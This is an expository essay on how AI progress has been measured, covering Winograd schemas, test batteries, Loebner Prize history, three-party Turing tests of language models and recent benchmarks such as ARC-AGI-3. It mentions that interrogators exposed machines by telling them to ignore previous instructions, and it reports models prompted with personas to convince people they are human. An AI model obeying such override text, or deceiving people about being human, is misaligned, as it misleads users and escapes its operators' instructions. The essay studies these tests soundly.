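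Even a system with real knowledge may not get any further. A programmer could fill a program with accurate facts about Burgundy wines and good rules for discussing them. If each new subject took just as much work by hand, success with wine would say little about when a program could discuss everything. (Hubert Dreyfus compared this sort of progress to climbing trees to reach the moon.)

The 1991 contest met none of these conditions. The entrants chose topics that suited their programs, and the programs relied on keywords and repetition, which would have failed with a judge who was free to probe. To assess the argument more fairly, we need a restricted test whose designers took the three premises seriously.

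### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque and colleagues designed such a test as an alternative to the Turing Test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. One of their examples is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer is the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose original example was about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either fear or advocate violence.

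The organisers show a contestant one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Every question has two possible answers, so a computer can mark the test and a contestant can't win by being evasive. Guessing scores 50 percent, and so does a program that relies only on the two nouns, because it gives the same answer to both versions and one of those answers is wrong.

The designers tried to remove easier clues too. They rejected a schema about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since only the women can be pregnant and only the pills carcinogenic. In a schema where a racing car zooms past a school bus, they changed the car to a delivery truck, because a program could learn from ordinary text to associate racing cars with speed. They believed the result was "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of English text would not help much unless the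 answers were already online.

All three premises had some support in the case of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, stressed that one simple question format could span many areas of common-sense knowledge, which is a claim that the format is representative. The sentences were paired to ensure that a system needed that knowledge. The website Commonsense Reasoning described the challenge as a promising way to track progress in automating common-sense reasoning, which assumes that the ability would carry over to other tasks.

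Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2016 contest with four entrants. The best system answered 58 percent of the 60 questions correctly, and the pass mark was 90 percent. Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China built that system, according to the organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Nobody won the prize, and the organisers cancelled the second round.

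When guessing can earn points, the floor effect sets in at the guessing rate rather than at zero. With 60 questions of two options each, that rate is 50 percent, so the score of 58 percent was only 8 points above the floor. Random guessing would score at least that well about 12 percent of the time, and the best of four random guessers would do so about 40 percent of the time.

Four years later, Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* that accuracy had reached around 90 percent on WSC273, a standard set of these questions. The best systems were language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, trained first on very large amounts of text and then on this kind of problem. A paper published in 2022 was titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

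Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, co-wrote the 2020 review. They and their co-authors concluded that the winning systems could resolve pronouns in short passages but had not demonstrated common sense or the ability to do other language tasks. They wrote that the designers, when proposing the challenge in 2012, had not foreseen how subtle a pattern neural networks would be able to find in text. They called for tests that probe more deeply but are still easy to run.

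In 2012 the designers argued that people can only answer these questions by using what they know about the world, and they expected the same to be true of machines. They dropped that expectation once machines could answer the questions, so they could be accused of changing the standard after it had been met. But the review had some independent evidence for the change, since even GPT-2, one of the best text generators of the time, often wrote incoherently. This evidence is indirect because the model that scored 90 percent was RoBERTa, not GPT-2, but RoBERTa couldn't hold an open-ended conversation either.

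Developers went on training larger language models on more text, and later models became good at a very wide range of language tasks. The rising scores on the challenge therefore did reflect a real advance, made by a method that could still improve a great deal. But nobody could have known from the scores in 2020 how much further the method would improve, because a narrow method that had reached its limit might also have scored 90 percent.

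### The case for restricted tests

In a good restricted test, every system answers the same questions, and the result doesn't depend on who is judging. Levesque and colleagues note that two people who read the transcript of a long conversation may reach different verdicts, which can't happen with a marked list of schemas.

Shieber criticises the Loebner contest but accepts that researchers must test language systems on limited tasks, such as transcribing speech and retrieving facts from a database. Researchers can score these without lay judges and set the difficulty just beyond what current systems can do. But he also thinks such tests reward shortcuts. At the Message Understanding Conferences, which the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored, entrants moved over several years to less and less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and filling in templates. Those methods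 suited the restricted task better than serious work on language did.

Restricted tests are most informative when a system fails them. If a system fails everywhere in a part that covers 30 percent of the full task, it can succeed in at most 70 percent of the whole, whatever we assume about abilities. The limit is often much lower, because the missing skill is needed throughout the task. Morgenstern told Scientific American that Apple's assistant Siri could not work out what pronouns referred to, and that this ruled out a real dialogue, since people always refer back to something they said earlier.

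When news stories said IBM's Watson was going to medical school, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that no program could score above 60 percent on an eighth-grade science test. His institute's system, Aristo, averaged 75 percent on fourth-grade science exams, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and its researchers wrote that no system came close to passing the full exam. Stating the restriction next to the score, as they did, is a good habit. These figures are about ten years old and are no guide to current systems.

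Another argument for restricted tasks is that scientists usually make progress by dividing a problem into parts and working on each one separately. A team that studies pronouns can learn from every failure what to fix, whereas a team whose program fails a test of unrestricted conversation may not know where to start.

### Poor performance on everything

In a 2004 lecture, the computer scientist Paul Cohen argued instead that a good challenge for AI should allow poor performance but require universal coverage. He agreed that a test nobody can pass provides no information, and that divide and conquer has worked well in many sciences, but he doubted that it would work for AI.

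His main example was a program that writes a five-page report on any subject, from the poetry of Jane Austen to penny stocks. At first it would paste together material from the web. Later its reports would be better organised, and eventually it would do some original writing. He preferred a program that wrote bad reports on everything to one that wrote excellent reports on a narrow, carefully chosen range of subjects. By the same reasoning, a program that plays any two-person strategy game badly is a better start than one that plays only chess, but brilliantly.

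Cohen preferred to start with a program that handles any subject, even poorly, rather than one that excels in a few. He gave two reasons. One can imagine how developers might improve the quality of a program that already handles any subject. And after fifty years of AI research, he saw little sign that programs that began by excelling in a few subjects ever expanded to the rest. His model was children, who do many things poorly but are complete agents from the beginning.

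The measure of breadth from the first section also favours his program. If one system scores 90 percent on a twentieth of all subjects and zero on the rest, and another scores 20 percent on every subject, the first averages 4.5 percent and the second 20 percent when subjects are weighted equally.

Cohen's proposal only works for tasks where a poor performance earns some points. A marker can give a bad report two out of ten, but the judge in an imitation game gives a bad conversationalist nothing. The average score can also be a misleading measure of usefulness. Advice on medicines that is right a fifth of the time is not useful, while a specialist system that is right nine times out of ten in one field may be very useful to people in that field.

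Cohen's view has held up well as a prediction about how AI would develop. Language models could write about almost any subject long before their text was reliable, and quality then improved across many subjects together. This history is less clearly evidence against using restricted tests to measure progress, since researchers tracked much of that improvement with narrow benchmarks.

### Adding up the parts

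If one part covers too little of the full task, organisers can test many parts and report the scores together, as a battery. About 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 to discuss replacements for the Turing Test, and settled on a competition with several events. The organisers reasoned that no single test can measure intelligence, just as no single test can measure athletic ability.

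Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, proposed a set of tests modelled on the Olympic decathlon. They list 21 candidate events, including understanding diagrams, translating, planning and working out the physics of everyday situations. Software would generate and mark the tests. Each event would have five levels, four based on human volunteers' results and a fifth for performance beyond any human level. The total would count for more than the score in any one event.

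Adams and colleagues worried about what they call a switch system, a set of narrow programs joined by a switch that sends each event to whichever program can do it. Legg and Hutter had raised the same problem for IQ tests, which rely on the assumption that the person taking them is not just a bundle of methods for common IQ questions. A computer might be just such a bundle, and could earn a respectable score while being almost useless outside the test. Adams and colleagues suggest that each event should combine a small number of abilities, and that the result of one event might serve as the input to another.

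Combining abilities makes a switch harder to build, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts within an event. One proposed event, meant to test understanding, gives the system the frames of a video in random order and asks for the original sequence. A program might do rather well by placing similar-looking frames next to each other, without understanding the video. A single restricted test has the same weakness, and adding twenty more events that share it would not remove it.

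A battery of tests of unrelated skills also doesn't measure how well a system uses them together. As with the ten-reply conversation, a system that gets each of ten skills right 90 percent of the time would average 90 percent on the separate tests but succeed only 35 percent of the time at a task that needs all ten.

A more recent battery comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The battery covers ten broad abilities derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by analysing which tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 percent means AGI. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, scored as follows.

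| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This battery covers far more than any single benchmark, and unlike a conversation test it shows where a system is weak. Anyone can write new tasks for an ability and mark the answers by hand, so a developer can't simply train a model on the test. However, two assessors who use different tasks may arrive at different scores. The battery also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so even a score of 100 percent would not cover everything that people do.

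The psychological theory supports the battery less than it may seem to. Its ten abilities summarise how people's scores on different tests correlate. A person who can repeat a list of digits backwards can usually keep track of other things too, so psychologists can use a short test. A machine's abilities need not correlate in the same way, so each test may show less about a machine than about a person.

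Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, but other weights are just as defensible. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent and GPT-4 would score 21 percent. If an assessor cared only about written work and dropped vision, hearing and speed, the scores would be 63 and 34 percent. The remaining distance to AGI therefore depends heavily on the weights, but no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high on all ten abilities.

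A weighted average also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which a real task may not allow. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A user might not notice the missing memory in a ten-minute conversation, but someone who talked to it every day for a month would expect it to remember what they had said the week before.

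## What happened when programs were set the full conversation test?

From 1995, judges in the Loebner Prize could talk to the programs about anything they liked. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won that year, having already won three of the four earlier contests, which had announced topics. It mostly turned people's remarks back into questions, a method that hardly depends on the subject, so the change put it at little disadvantage.

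### The open contests

The prize had three levels, according to Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Each year, the program the judges ranked most human-like won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The silver medal and $25,000 were for fooling half the judges in typed conversation, and the gold medal and $100,000 were for a version of the test that went beyond text, but no program ever won either medal.

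The contest's conditions kept changing. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003, at least 20 minutes with each pair of contestants from 2004 to 2007, five minutes with each pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. In 2004 and 2005 the contest took place in Hugh Loebner's New York apartment.

A few people won repeatedly. Weintraub and Bruce Wilcox each won four times, Wilcox with several different programs. Steve Worswick won five times with a program called Mitsuku, and between them he and Wilcox won every prize from 2013 to 2019.

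Most of the programs still relied on keywords and stock replies. Paul Cohen, whose case for universal coverage appeared in the last section, once asked an entrant whether its nose was between its mouth and its eyes, and it replied that it couldn't tell him. He then told it that his daughter's name was Allegra and asked what her name was, and it replied by asking whether she was a big part of his problem. In 2007 Loebner screened entries with similarly simple questions, such as what a hammer is for and whether a train or a plane is faster, but a program could qualify without answering them sensibly.

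In 2008, at the University of Reading, Fred Roberts's program Elbot came close to fooling 30 percent of judges, which people often treat as Turing's pass mark. More than a hundred judges tried out 13 entries in a preliminary round, and five programs took part in the final. The 12 judges in the final had five minutes at a time to talk to two hidden contestants on a split screen. Elbot fooled three of them in these paired tests, or 25 percent, and a fourth would have taken it to 33 percent. Eugene Goostman and Ultra Hal fooled one each.

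Twelve judges are too few for that near miss to mean much. Three successes in 12 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent. Even Elbot's lead is doubtful, because two equally convincing programs that fool four judges between them will split them three to one or wider about 59 percent of the time.

The last contest, in Swansea in 2019, was no longer a Turing Test. It had no human contestants, and members of the public, including schoolchildren, spent four days chatting with 17 programs that they knew were programs. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) gives 2019 as the year the prize ended.

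### Ranks without distances

The bronze medal always went to somebody. Ranking got round the floor effect, but a rank depends only on the other entrants.

In 2014 four programs reached the final. Every judge ranked Wilcox's Rose first, giving it an average rank of 1, and the others averaged 2.25, 3.25 and 3.5. These averages would have been the same if all four programs had been twice as good or half as good, as long as the judges ranked them in the same order. Including people in the ranking adds only that they ranked above the programs.

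Ranks from different years can't be combined into a trend either, because the entrants, judges and session lengths all changed. Organisers could have partly solved this by entering the same old program every year under the same rules. If judges preferred the new winner to the old program 60 percent of the time in one year and 90 percent five years later, that would be evidence of progress, though it still wouldn't show how far the winner was from passing for a person. PC Therapist's run of victories provides a similar, unplanned comparison. It suggests that the other entrants made little progress between 1991 and 1995, but it isn't evidence about researchers who didn't enter.

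Researchers mostly stayed away. Shieber wrote that almost all the early entrants were amateurs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the contest a publicity stunt. He offered a prize to anyone who could stop it, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

### Shieber on prizes for flying

Shieber objected to the prize as an incentive. He compared it with the £5,000 Kremer prize, which the British industrialist Henry Kremer set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor, pedalled by Bryan Allen.

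Shieber thinks the Kremer prize worked for two reasons. It had a clear purpose, because nobody was building human-powered aircraft in 1959 and the money gave people a reason to start. The task was also just beyond existing technology. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the human body well enough that the winning team could succeed by combining that knowledge, without any new basic discovery. He contrasts this with a prize that the Paris newspaper *La Justice* offered around 1912 for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back. Nobody ever won it, and an award-winning flight at the time covered one metre at a height of ten centimetres.

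He then imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year for the highest flight. A clever man wins the first contest with big springs on his shoes. A year is not long enough to invent the wing, so everybody else builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress because the contestants are still making springs. (Robert Epstein had said almost the same about AI after the 1991 contest.) Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter eventually but doesn't help anyone jump higher this year.

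The history of the Loebner Prize supports both claims in the story. The first is that an annual prize rewards whatever gives a small advantage by next year, which in conversation meant more stock replies and better ways to change the subject. The second is that scores can stay flat while the underlying science advances. When PC Therapist won again in 1992, against only two other programs, Shieber added a postscript to his paper saying that bigger springs had prevailed.

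Shieber's rule about difficulty is hard to apply because someone has to know beforehand what lies just beyond current technology. The Loebner organisers were also confident in 1991, when they predicted that a program would pass within 10 to 20 years. Shieber's best reply is that people who knew about flight could point to the established science they would use, but nobody could do that for conversation.

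The Kremer prize was also all or nothing, so a plane that came down halfway round the course won no money. But anyone could measure how far it had flown, and by 1977 several teams were flying substantial distances. Entrants in the conversation test had no similar way to measure how close a failed program had come to passing.

Shieber doubted that a better contest was possible. He argued that a test easy enough for the programs of the time would reward tricks, and that they would fail a harder one. He proposed an occasional award, modeled on the Nobel prizes, for discoveries that a committee thought likely to matter in the long run. His closest precedent was the Leibniz award for automatic theorem proving, which reserved $100,000 for a major new theorem and gave smaller interim awards for foundational and promising work. Such an award might well have drawn better researchers, but it would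 have relied on the committee's opinion about which work was promising instead of measuring progress, and the committee could be wrong for decades.

### Whitby and Cohen on failed tests

In 1996, the computer scientist Blay Whitby criticized the test itself. He wrote that it is all or nothing, so it gives no idea what partial success would look like. He also wrote a mock history in which the Turing Test inspires AI researchers from 1950, distracts them from 1966, distracts mainly philosophers from 1973, and is "consigned to history" in 1990.

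Cohen went further and wrote that "tests that cannot be passed provide no information". Taken literally, this is too strong, because 24 years of failures in open contests were good evidence that none of the entrants could hold a conversation.

His other complaint, which would apply even with perfect measurement, was that a failed test doesn't show the programmer what to fix. He compared it to a form rejection letter after a job interview, which doesn't mention whether the problem was the candidate's qualifications or their shirt. Going to the moon was different, because engineers could see how to get there and could test their progress at each stage.

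These complaints need different remedies. Partial credit would answer Whitby's, at least if judges could agree on how to award it. A report on which replies gave the program away would help with Cohen's, and the transcripts from the Loebner contests already contained much of that information. Anyone could see that the programs forgot what people had told them, but better feedback would not have solved that problem, because nobody knew how to make them remember it and use it in an open conversation.

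Cohen concluded that the Turing Test is a goal and that researchers need something else as a test. He wanted a challenge that is only slightly out of reach and gets harder every year, as in robot soccer.

### The case for keeping the full task

In his own defence, Loebner told a reporter in 1991, "People had been discussing AI, but nobody was doing anything about it." Shieber disputed this by pointing to the several thousand members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

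A better defence of the test is that it covers many abilities. Daniel Dennett argued that nothing could win the imitation game fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. A program that passed could therefore be expected to do well at other tasks, though one that failed might do well at them too. Cohen accepted that this is the test's great attraction. No one would claim the same for recognising objects in pictures or beating the world chess champion.

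A fixed goal also keeps researchers from redefining success. By 2020 the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge had to explain why a score of 90 percent on their test did not show common sense after all. Nobody had to revise the conversation test when Mitsuku won its fifth bronze medal, because the program was clearly nowhere near the goal. And a task that stays the same lets researchers compare very old systems with very new ones, if they hold the conditions constant. The Loebner organisers never did, but two cognitive scientists eventually put a program from the 1960s into the same experiment as the latest language models.

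### Language models in a three-party test

In 2014, the organisers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test, based on the 30 percent figure. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have excused its gaps in knowledge and imperfect English. *Human or Not?*, an online game from the 2020s, gave players two minutes to decide whether they were talking to a person or a language model. About 1.5 million people played, and they identified the models 60 percent of the time.

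Jones and Bergen (2026) reported a much more careful experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays users to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then picked the one they thought was human. A machine that seemed as human as the person would be picked 50 percent of the time.

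The machines were three language models and a version of ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B played in two forms. One had a minimal prompt telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human, plus some background information. The other also had instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose this persona after trying out five prompts and seven models. Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human this often:

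| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona, in both groups. Under this rule, a small experiment is easier to pass than a large one. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42 percent of its 76 games with Prolific interrogators, which is not significantly below half. The same percentage in 400 games would have been significantly below half. The researchers included ELIZA partly to guard against this problem, and interrogators in both groups told it from a person significantly more often than chance.

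GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators that it was the human 73 percent of the time, but this also shows that it was not indistinguishable from the people it played against. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that a machine should never do better than 50 percent in this kind of game, since it can't be more human than a human. If interrogators choose the machine about three times out of four, they are detecting a real difference between the contestants and misinterpreting it. Someone who reversed each of their decisions would have been right 73 percent of the time.

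ELIZA's 23 percent means that the bottom of the scale in this experiment was well above zero. If some interrogators guessed and the rest always spotted ELIZA, 46 percent of the verdicts would have to be guesses to produce that score. Elbot's 25 percent in 2008, also in a five-minute paired test, is about what a program from the 1960s achieved in 2025. The comparison is rough because the judges and rules differed, but it makes Elbot's near miss look much less like progress.

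GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, even though it can answer questions on almost any subject and ELIZA can't retain a name from the previous sentence. Each played well over a hundred games, so a lack of data doesn't explain their similar scores. Interrogators could spot both, presumably for different reasons, but the test doesn't record those reasons. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its win rate from 36 to 73 percent without adding any knowledge or skill.

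### How interrogators used their five minutes

Interrogators could ask about anything, but the median conversation had only eight messages, about four from each side. Interrogators made small talk about daily life and personal details in 61 percent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of all games. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

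Small talk covers a narrow part of the full task, and language models have seen a great deal of it. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, although those who did so may simply have been more skilful. Interrogators mostly justified their verdicts by the style of the writing and the flow of the conversation, and seldom by anything people usually associate with intelligence. In the early 1990s Dennett suggested that the Loebner Prize would for a long time teach researchers more about social psychology than about AI, and this part of the 2025 data supports his suggestion.

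Most of these games therefore tested little of the breadth that the test's defenders value. Jones and Bergen conclude that the results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

### More time, stricter rules and better judges

Temtsin and colleagues reject the claim that any program has passed. They argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions, which set no time limit and compare the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. On their reading, the machine passes if interrogators are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man.

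The researchers ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with 37 trials of each. Participants practised beforehand, sat in supervised rooms and took as long as they liked. The researchers excluded interrogators with a background in computer science or philosophy from the computer game, because Turing had said judges should not be experts on machines.

Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of 37 trials. They identified the man in only 16 of another 37, which is consistent with guessing. Trials to identify the computer took a median of 12 minutes, and trials to identify the man took a median of 24. Only four of the 74 trials ended within five minutes, the usual limit, so interrogators evidently wanted more time.

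The computer in this experiment was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, prompted to answer in formal language in up to two sentences. That seems a poor way to pass as a student, and Jones and Bergen's results show how much a prompt matters. They also report that participants in earlier three-party tests with older language models identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time. Temtsin and colleagues have shown that one model with one prompt failed under strict conditions. They suggest that the result may extend to other language models, but those models would need to be tested.

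In their own follow-up, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 new Prolific participants. They fixed every game at 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Conversations were nearly three times as long. Temtsin and colleagues report that interrogators were right in 41 percent of the games against GPT-5 with the persona and 44 percent of those against LLaMA with the persona, so the machines won 59 and 56 percent.

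LLaMA gives the cleanest comparison because it was tested at both lengths with interrogators from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65 percent to 56 percent in the longer conversations. This drop could be chance, since it would be just short of the usual threshold for significance even if all 396 of the later games had been LLaMA's. Both models' win rates stayed at or above half when the conversation was tripled in length. Nobody knows whether the machines would fail with still more time, a question Temtsin and colleagues raise.

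Other studies offer mixed evidence on the effect of conversation length. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read online discussions picked out the human one 61 percent of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant link between duration and accuracy in their trials. However, their interrogators decided when to stop, so easy cases may have ended early, hiding any benefit from extra time.

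Some software can tell the human from the machine more accurately than the human interrogators did. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and asked it to pick the human in each pair. The original interrogators had been right in 55 percent of these pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89 percent. When the machine had a persona, accuracy fell to 40 percent for the interrogators and 59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while GPTZero remained accurate.

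So the models that passed had left traces in their writing that people didn't notice. That doesn't necessarily count against their ability to converse. GPTZero classifies text by how predictable the words are, and it did little better than chance on ELIZA, which any attentive reader can spot. Some of the newer judges may also have seen text from the older models during training. Still, the result means that a pass always depends on the kind of judge. In the original study, interrogators who knew about language models or used them often were not consistently more accurate.

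Other giveaways have little to do with competence. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which used a group-chat version of the test with several people and several AI systems, the machines' messages were more than three times as long as the people's, a difference that a developer could presumably fix with one line in the prompt.

### Who was to blame for the Loebner failures?

Short sessions and untrained judges helped the Loebner programs, so they can't explain why the programs failed. Under Temtsin and colleagues' conditions, GPT-4-Turbo fooled one interrogator in 37, while even ELIZA won nearly a quarter of its games in the hurried online format. The Loebner programs would probably have done worse with more time and better judges.

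What short sessions did spoil was the comparison between programs, because verdicts that are guesses can't separate the second-best program from the fourth.

Weak incentives are a more plausible excuse. The contests offered a few thousand dollars a year and leading researchers scorned them, so they mostly measured what hobbyists could build in their spare time. A university group with a large budget might have built a better conversational program in 2005, but I see no sign that it would have passed. The $100,000 prize was available throughout, a company that could pass would have had commercial reasons to show it, and even in 2019 the best text generators often drifted off topic.

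Most of the failure therefore came from the full task itself, which nobody knew how to do.

### What the failures foretold

The winning program in the Loebner contest fooled 50 percent of judges in 1991 (PC Therapist), when topics were restricted, and 25 percent in 2008 (Elbot), when they were not. Even allowing for that change, plotting the winners' results would not have helped anyone predict what came next. The last Loebner contest took place in 2019, and by 2025 a language model was winning most of its games against people.

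People's predictions were not much more accurate. The Loebner organisers predicted a pass in 10 to 20 years, a period that ended in 2011. In 1950, Turing expected rapid progress, but in 1952 he told a radio audience that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass. If the 2025 results count as a pass, it took about 75 years.

The failures accurately showed what programs could do at the time. In nearly 25 years of open contests, no program won the silver medal, and none deserved it. But the failures were a poor measure of how fast research was advancing, which is how Epstein used them when he concluded that AI had made little progress in 25 years. Shieber's forecast has held up much better. He wrote that progress was scattered across many small results, some of which might lead to a dramatic demonstration at a time nobody could predict.

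Shieber mentioned perplexity as one of the technical measures that researchers used for restricted language tasks. In its usual form, it measures how badly a program predicts the next word of a text. Developers train large language models to make this prediction. Researchers who followed perplexity could see their models improve year after year, while programs that relied on stock replies kept winning the Loebner Prize. But the researchers had no way to work out how low perplexity would have to fall before a model could pass for a person.

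## What became of recent benchmarks that began near zero?

Paul Cohen complained that a test nobody can pass provides no information. He was referring to a test that programs went on failing for decades. On several recent benchmarks, every system also scored near zero at first, but scores on most of them soon rose, in two cases almost to the maximum. We can therefore check how informative the early scores were.

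### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of small computer games designed to test how well a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and on each turn can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation made 25 games public and tests commercial models on 55 others.

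The score rewards players who need few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, it earns

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 percent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

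At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. These figures come from an April revision of the paper. In the original version, Gemini led with 0.37 percent.

The ranking of the models means very little, because completing the easy first level of a single game as efficiently as a person adds about 0.12 points to the overall score, more than the gap between first and second place. The scores themselves are also hard to interpret. A model could score 0.50 percent by completing the first level of four games as efficiently as a person, or by completing the first level of all 55 games with between three and four times as many actions as a person. So the floor effect appeared even though the scoring gives partial credit.

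The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 percent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. A game that only 30 percent of people could finish would pass this check about 85 percent of the time. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is a better guide to ordinary performance than the foundation's 100 percent.

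The machine scores then rose quickly. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### The effect of the harness

The same page also lists a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense a long history instead of dropping the oldest part.

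OpenAI had pointed out this problem in July. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing problems in mathematics but did so badly on simple puzzles. When they read its attempts, they found that the harness discarded its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

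With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on its reasoning setting. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. In the standard harness, it scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2 percent) than at the low setting (17.5 percent), perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more in the notes it keeps.

The foundation had argued at launch that the official test should use no special harness. It cited an experiment with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three of the public games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent with this harness, but in another it scored 0 either way. This is a good reason to distrust software designed for particular games, but a weaker argument against letting a model remember its own reasoning, which is useful in almost any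 long task.

Models should be compared using the same harness, though. Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage made this mistake and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement. The harness alone doesn't explain the low scores at launch either. If better memory had tripled Opus 4.6's score, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol's on the public games, Opus 4.6 would still have scored only 1.5 percent.

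ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes real situations difficult.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 as a set of 50 exceptionally hard mathematics problems. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer, which is often a whole number or a formula. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. There is no human score to compare with, but Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

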